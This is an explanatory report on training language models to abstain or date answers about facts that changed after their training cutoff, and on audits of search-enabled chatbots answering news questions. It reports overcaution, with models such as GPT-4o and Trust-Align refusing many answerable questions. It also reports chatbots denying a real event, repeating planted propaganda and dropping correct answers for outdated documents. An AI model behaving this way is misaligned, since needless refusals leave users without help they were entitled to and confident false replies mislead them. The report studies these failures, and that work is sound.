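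None of this shows that the model learns how quickly facts go out of date. If a developer trains it in April 2026, soon after its cutoff, "A" is still correct and earns a point. The model then gives the same answer in December. It has learned how well it remembers the name, but not how likely A is to have left since. To learn that, it needs training questions about facts that changed after its cutoff. CRAG includes some questions about live prices, but its overall score combines them with questions about facts that never change.

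### Training on questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on TimeQA, a set of questions about who held a position or relationship at a given time. Each question comes with a document, and some have no answer. For example, nobody was Anna Karina's husband in 1966, because she had divorced the year before. Apart from half a point for correct formatting, the reward was:

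- 1 point for abstaining when there is no answer
- up to 2 points for an answer that matches the key
- 0 for any wrong answer or needless abstention

After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the answer key exactly on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, beating GPT-4o by 3.5 and 5.8 percentage points. Compared with a model trained only on examples, it correctly abstained more often on the easier questions. On the harder ones, it correctly abstained less often and answered many more questions that had no answer.

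The share of unanswerable questions in training had a large effect. The model largely ignored the option to abstain when the share was 12.4%, but abstained on everything when it was 50%. The reward explains the difference. Ignoring credit for partial matches, a model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones earns more reward by answering than by abstaining at 12.4% if it gets more than about 7% of the answerable questions right. At 50%, it has to get more than half of them right, which was probably too much for a model this small.

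Abstention also failed to carry over to other subjects. Before training, the small model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test, but it was far too cautious and also declined 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it correctly abstained on only 11 of the unanswerable questions, so it had become too willing to answer.

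TimeQA covers past periods and supplies a document, so it tests whether a model can match facts to dates, not whether the model recognises that its own information is out of date.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried a different kind of reward, which deducts points for reasoning that continues after the model has noticed missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning that comes afterwards)

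Training with a reward that counts abstention as right on unanswerable questions raised abstention on them by about 15 points across four small models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. A plain reward for right replies also improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so much of the gain probably came from including them. The extra term in the first reward mainly made the reasoning shorter.

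### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer with a confidence figure *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, called RLCR, uses this reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. Reporting the true probability always gives the highest score on average. For example, if "A" has an 82% chance of being right, as estimated earlier for a five-year post, reporting 0.82 scores 0.67 points on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.64 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.57.

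Under this reward, a model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so the answer most likely to be right also earns the most. Some other measures don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

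The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with supporting passages, after removing some of the passages. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The last two columns cover six sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on.

| Version | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
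|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than a point. On other tasks, the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error, to 0.21. That is still large, and a model that states 90% confidence on an unfamiliar subject could be right much less often.

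RLCR doesn't make a model refuse anything, so the model still gives both right and wrong answers. A product could hide answers when the model's confidence is below the break-even probability, and a developer could change that limit without retraining the model. Wei and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary because RLCR improves how confidently a model answers, while TruthRL improves its decisions about whether to answer.

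For Velmora Freight, a reply such as "A, 82% confident" would warn the user but give no date. The figure might also be too high, because none of the test sets was designed around facts that changed after training. The model could learn to report its 95% chance of remembering the name correctly and ignore the chance that A has left.

### Preference pairs that favour abstaining

A developer can also add pairs in which the preferred reply is an admission of ignorance. DPO trains on each pair by minimising

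−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)])

where *w* is the preferred reply and *l* the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the reward replaced by how much more likely a reply has become.

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented realistic events from 2030 to 2035, such as elections and typhoons, so that no model could have read about them. They teach a model some of these events with SYNAPSE, a method that uses articles and preference pairs. The pairs train the model to favor the new answer on facts it has been taught over an outdated answer, an invented one or a needless refusal. They also train it to abstain rather than invent an answer about events and details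 it hasn't been taught.

The researchers then asked 258 questions that a model should decline, about other events of the same years, events after 2035 and details that appeared nowhere in training. The table shows how often three models abstained:

| Model | Before | New events only | With general preference data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
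| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Llama got only six more questions right, and Olmo got 29 fewer. In the middle column, two models abstained less than before, even though 40% of the pairs taught them to abstain. Learning many new facts about the 2030s may have made them more willing to answer any question about that decade.

Training on the full mixture reduced the model's other knowledge only slightly, with drops of 0.5 to 1.8 points on a test of general facts. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much of that drop came from refused questions. They do show that caution can keep a model from using new information. With methods that looked up the new facts for Llama without retraining it, the model averaged 17% accuracy and abstained 73% of the time, partly because the methods often failed to find the relevant facts.

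In the abstention pairs, the rejected answer is always invented. For Velmora Freight, training on these pairs would teach a model to prefer refusing over answering "C". No pair compares a refusal with "A", which was once true, or the dated answer with the undated one.

DPO may also be a weaker way to teach abstention than reinforcement learning. When Wei and colleagues tried it in place of GRPO, the average truthfulness score over four benchmarks was −10.1, compared with 25.6 for TruthRL. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs raised the score to 12.6 after three rounds, but a fourth round lowered it to −2.0.

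### Training on critiques of later claims

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which a model knows later facts and should ignore them. For example, someone testing an investment strategy might ask a model to describe Twitter as of May 2015. The answer shouldn't mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022.

Their method, temporal critique fine-tuning, trains a smaller model to critique answers rather than to produce ideal ones. A stronger model first reads a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, then explains which claims, if any, postdate the cutoff and judges whether the answer is acceptable. The smaller model learns to write the same critique. The researchers repeated each factual question with cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event and with differently worded instructions, so that the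 model had to judge an answer against a date.

The trained model then answers questions directly, without writing a critique first. Average leakage of later facts fell by 41.9 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 37.8 points for one with 14 billion. For predictions, the measure counts any correct answer about a later event as a leak, so it would also penalise a good forecast. A model could lower its leakage by refusing everything, so the researchers checked separately whether answers were still useful.

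This training can't teach a model that B has replaced A, because it depends on the model knowing the later fact. But it does teach the model to connect a claim with the time when it became known, which the dated answer requires. A model with this skill might avoid dating an old name to March 2026. Ding and colleagues designed their tests for leakage, so it is still unclear whether the skill extends to dating a model's latest information.

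### Abstention training on facts after the cutoff

Thakur and colleagues used their Minecraft questions to test three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Ravikumar lists one of them, Abstain-R1, among work that uses a three-level reward. When given retrieved documents, all three abstained more often than the models they were built from on questions about features added after the cutoff, so the training carried over to new facts.

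They also declined many questions they could have answered. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, even though the search had found the relevant passage for 91% of them. Some models without this training already had a similar balance between the two rates. The training mostly made the models more cautious and did not make them better at recognising which questions to decline.

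None of these remedies rewards the dated answer for being true about March. A developer could add such a reward to the three-level scheme by giving a dated answer 1 point if the person still holds the post, 0.5 if they held it on the stated date but have since left, and −1 if the claim was never true. On the earlier assumptions, the average rewards nine months after the cutoff would be:

| Reply | Five-year post | One-year post |
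|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Undated answer | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| Dated answer | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The dated answer scores highest in both cases, and including the date never loses a point when the name is still right. The answer key would need to include past office-holders, and the scheme would have to leave out questions about prices, because a correctly dated gold price from March would get half a point despite being nearly useless.

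## Search tools and audits of chatbots on current news

Many of the chatbots that people use for news can now search the web, and this changes which replies are honest. "I don't have current information about who heads Velmora Freight" is a fair reply from a model that can't look anything up. From a model that has a search tool and didn't use it, the same sentence is misleading, because the model could have found the name in seconds. A grader therefore has to know which tools the model had and what it did with them:

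| What happened | Fair grade for the bare refusal |
|---|---|
| The model had no search tool | Honest abstention |
| It had a search tool but didn't use it | Failure to search |
| It searched and found only pages from before B's appointment | Honest abstention, though a dated answer would help more |
| It searched and found a page naming B | Needless refusal |

### The decision to search

To answer a question about the present, a model with a search tool has to:

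1. notice that the answer may have changed since its cutoff
2. search for recent pages
3. check the dates of the pages and decide which still apply
4. answer, ask the user for a missing detail, or decline

Failures at different steps can produce the same wrong reply. A model that says A runs Velmora Freight may not have searched, may have found only old pages, or may have found B's name but trusted an older page. A grader using an answer key would mark the reply wrong in all three cases, but a developer would have to fix something different in each.

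Searching also takes time and money, so most products don't do it for every question. An automated system decides from the prompt and its context whether a search is worthwhile.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT denied both the invasion and the capture, replying "That didn't happen". The version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and *Wired* described such errors as expected behaviour.

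The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data can't fully explain the first reply. The Tow Center attributes the failure to ChatGPT being inconsistent about when it searches. It calls this a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search on its own when a question needs it.

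This diagnosis is plausible, but one repeated prompt can't confirm it. Far more news coverage existed by 5 January, which may have made a search more likely to happen and to succeed. The companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search, so outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT failed to search on 3 January or searched and found nothing useful. *Wired* reported wildly wrong answers from only some of the chatbots, which suggests news of the raid was already available to the others.

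Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also denied the capture. Its spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and the Tow Center explains that the product spends less computing power on replies to flagged questions. A question about a sudden, dramatic event can look like a hoax, so such a filter may block a search when the user most needs one.

The Tow Center considers Perplexity's reply technically accurate because it said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That statement was correct and dated, but the reply also said that no such invasion had taken place and suggested that the user had seen misinformation, both without a date. A grader who checked only the sentence about the presidency would pass a reply that was wrong about what the user asked.

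Even without a search tool, ChatGPT should have neither confirmed nor denied the capture, which is Anthropic's rule for Claude.

### How often search finds the answer

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with their own search tools for two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News stories in six languages. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

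Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a separate comparison, turning search off lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. The models could evidently guess many answers from background knowledge but needed search for the rest.

Over 70% of the errors happened because a model found the wrong source or no relevant source. When it found the right one, it almost always gave the right answer. All the models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and its pages often lacked the details in the Hindi stories.

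These results probably overstate how well the chatbots do for ordinary users. BBC stories are easy to find online, and on a day when the researchers removed the answer options, accuracy fell by an average of 16% to 17%. Suzgun and colleagues retried any reply without a readable choice up to three times, then marked it wrong, so a model that admitted it had found no relevant source would have scored the same as one that picked a wrong option. The study shows how often search failed but not whether the models recognised the failure.

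The models were much less reliable when a question contained a false detail, as it might if the user misremembered a story. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model that spotted the most false details (80%) came second in accuracy, behind one that spotted only 59% but was better at finding the right facts.

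### When an old document overrides a correct answer

A search can also make an answer worse. Suppose the model would correctly answer from memory that A took over Velmora Freight in 2025, but a search returns a 2023 article that names A's predecessor. If the model relies on the article, it will name the predecessor instead of A.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, September 2026) measured how often models change a correct answer after being given an outdated document. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. In one, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The researchers first asked each model a question without any documents. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a document that supported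 the old answer.

Llama changed 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37% when given an outdated document without being told to trust it. Telling the models to follow the document raised those figures to 66% and 75%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory, but changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

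The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use new information. They have trouble recognising when a document no longer applies. To test this directly, the researchers took 50 of the cases and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. The document was still valid on one date and out of date on the other. They measured

gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

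A model that ignores the date scores 0, and one that always switches at the right time scores 1. Giving the models the dates alone changed their answers only slightly. With a prompt that also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 70B did so in 47 cases when this information appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a table. Smaller models improved less.

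This remedy is hard to apply to Velmora Freight. A 2023 article can't include the date when the chief executive will leave, so the search must also find a later page that gives the limit. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking documents partly by date and by signs that something had replaced them. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but most of the problem remained.

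The main experiment gave the models a single document, but a web search usually returns several. A newer page among the results could correct the old one, so the rates may be lower in real searches. However, a search about a small company may find only one old article.

### When a model declines despite usable results

The opposite error is to refuse when the documents contain the answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built one of the two tests in *RefusalBench* from 100 questions that all the leading models could answer from a supplied passage. They edited the questions and passages to add faults, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. A model should still answer if the fault is minor, but refuse and give the right reason if it is serious.

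GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Models that made fewer needless refusals tended to miss more necessary ones (correlation −0.78). Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at refusing for the right reason, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% in a second test with several documents per question. Letting it reason longer changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

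One of the faults closely matches the Velmora case. The researchers illustrate it with a passage that leaves out a chief executive's name. When a single passage lacked a necessary fact, the models on average identified the problem 88% of the time and answered anyway 12% of the time. With several documents, they answered anyway 57% of the time. The two tests used different questions and partly different models, but the gap is large. It may arise because more documents contain more names that a model can mistake for the right one.

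The 60% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o would refuse after an ordinary search. Every answerable question in the test contained a deliberate minor fault, and the prompt offered a list of refusal codes, which may have encouraged refusals. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

None of these experiments tests the full choice between searching, asking and declining. Suzgun and colleagues' models could search but had to pick an option, while Muhamed and colleagues' models could decline but had no search tool and no way to ask a question. A better test would mix questions that need different first steps:

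| Question | Best first step |
|---|---|
| Who heads Velmora Freight? | Search |
| Has the maker recalled my tablets? (no product or batch number given) | Ask |
| Who will head Velmora Freight in 2035? | Decline |

Graders could then score the first step separately from the final answer. A model that always searches would do well on the first question but waste time on the other two.

### How news audits count a non-answer

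News auditors test finished products, usually by asking about current stories and having people grade the replies. Suppose a user asks about a false story that police have arrested someone. A chatbot that replies "I have no current information about that" doesn't spread the story, but it doesn't correct it either.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, has scored non-answers in two ways. In an early audit of Russian propaganda, described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, it put them in the same "No Misinformation" category as replies that corrected the false story. In its later monthly audits, it counts them as failures. For the June 2025 edition, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, collected 330 replies from 11 chatbots. Of these, 94 repeated a false claim, 38 gave no answer and 198 corrected the claim.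 NewsGuard combined the first two groups to get a "fail rate" of 40%.

NewsGuard now publishes the audit quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The May 2026 edition again covers 11 chatbots and ten false claims, but its public summary gives no rates.

NPR, the US public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on a separate test in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Researchers put 30 questions about 15 false stories to six chatbots with internet access. Graders checked whether each reply began with an accurate answer or challenge, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They labelled a reply a "debunk" if it met all three criteria, a "fail" if it met none, and "muddled" if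 it met only some.

The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. Search engines left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. A search engine failed when the only relevant results on its first page repeated the false story. NPR had no separate category for non-answers, and a bare refusal would probably get three noes.

NPR also penalises a warning that comes too late. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI treated a fake magazine report as real and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk. Google objected to the method, arguing that many "failed" replies from its products gave useful context and links.

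The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a broader study in October 2025. It covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. According to Radiodays Europe, the core of the test was 30 news questions for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025), journalists rated more than 2,700 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies and major accuracy problems in 20%.

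That 20% covers both outdated and invented information, so it would include both the undated "A" and the invented "C". A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists refusing legitimate news questions and using an over-confident tone as faults, and an answer that says how recent its information is could avoid both.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims. In August 2026, it reported that multiple models gave misinformation both before and after it published its own articles on the claims (Full Fact, 2026). The later errors are more serious for a chatbot with search, because a correction was available by then.

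Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, and its scoring suits the Velmora question better than that of the other audits. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and staff graded replies to 22 of the questions by hand. One of the five criteria is timeliness, which covers whether a reply is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. A dated answer could therefore earn credit for warning that it may be dated. Full Fact found many accurate replies, but some chatbots presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure.

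### Whether fewer refusals brought more errors

NewsGuard's figures suggest that chatbots stopped refusing to answer and started repeating falsehoods instead. The August 2024 and August 2025 figures come from its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the July 2025 figures from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes non-answers.

| Audit | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim corrected | False claims as a share of answers |
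|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, false claims rose by 17 and corrections rose by 14. Whether that was an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. If a correction earns one point, the 2025 chatbots score higher only when the penalty for a false claim is less than about 0.8 points. The fail rate improved from 49% to 35%, but NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) attributes this only to chatbots no longer declining to answer.

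Answering more often doesn't explain the whole rise in false claims. If the chatbots had answered every question in August 2024 with the same error rate as on the ones they did answer, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time, still below the later rate of 35%. The questions they declined may have been harder, which could account for some of the difference.

The monthly figures are less consistent with a simple trade-off between non-answers and false claims. Both fell between June and July 2025. In August, false claims rose by 15 points while non-answers fell by 5. Even if every lost non-answer had become a false claim, that would explain only a third of the increase.

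Some of these swings probably come from changes in the questions. NewsGuard chooses new false claims for each edition, and some spread more widely or are harder to check than others. In June 2025, six of 11 chatbots repeated a false report about a Chinese cargo plane flying to Iran. Established newspapers had also published the report. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) focused on a single Russian propaganda network.

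Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers also made chatbots more willing to answer while giving them access to the web. NewsGuard attributes much of the increase to the web, where propagandists plant false stories for chatbots to find. That can't fully explain why Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from 0 to 46% in a year (Euronews, 2025), since Perplexity already searched the web in 2024. A single chatbot's rate is also imprecise, because each received only 30 prompts in the June audit.

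NewsGuard says that in some of the earlier refusals the chatbots cited a knowledge cutoff, while in others they avoided sensitive subjects. Before the UK election in July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined election questions while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them. A fall in refusals can therefore reflect a change of policy on politics as well as better access to current information.

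The BBC's results point the other way. ASIS International reports that the share of replies to BBC-specific questions with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in the later one with the EBU. According to the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, refusals fell over the same period from 3% to almost none. If that is right, significant issues became less common even as the chatbots refused less, though the drop in refusals is too small to have had much effect on the overall result.

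To separate these causes, an auditor would have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, and with and without an instruction to decline when unsure. If errors rose mainly when the model had to answer, the cause would be the loss of refusals, but if they rose mainly when it could search, the cause would more likely be the pages it found.
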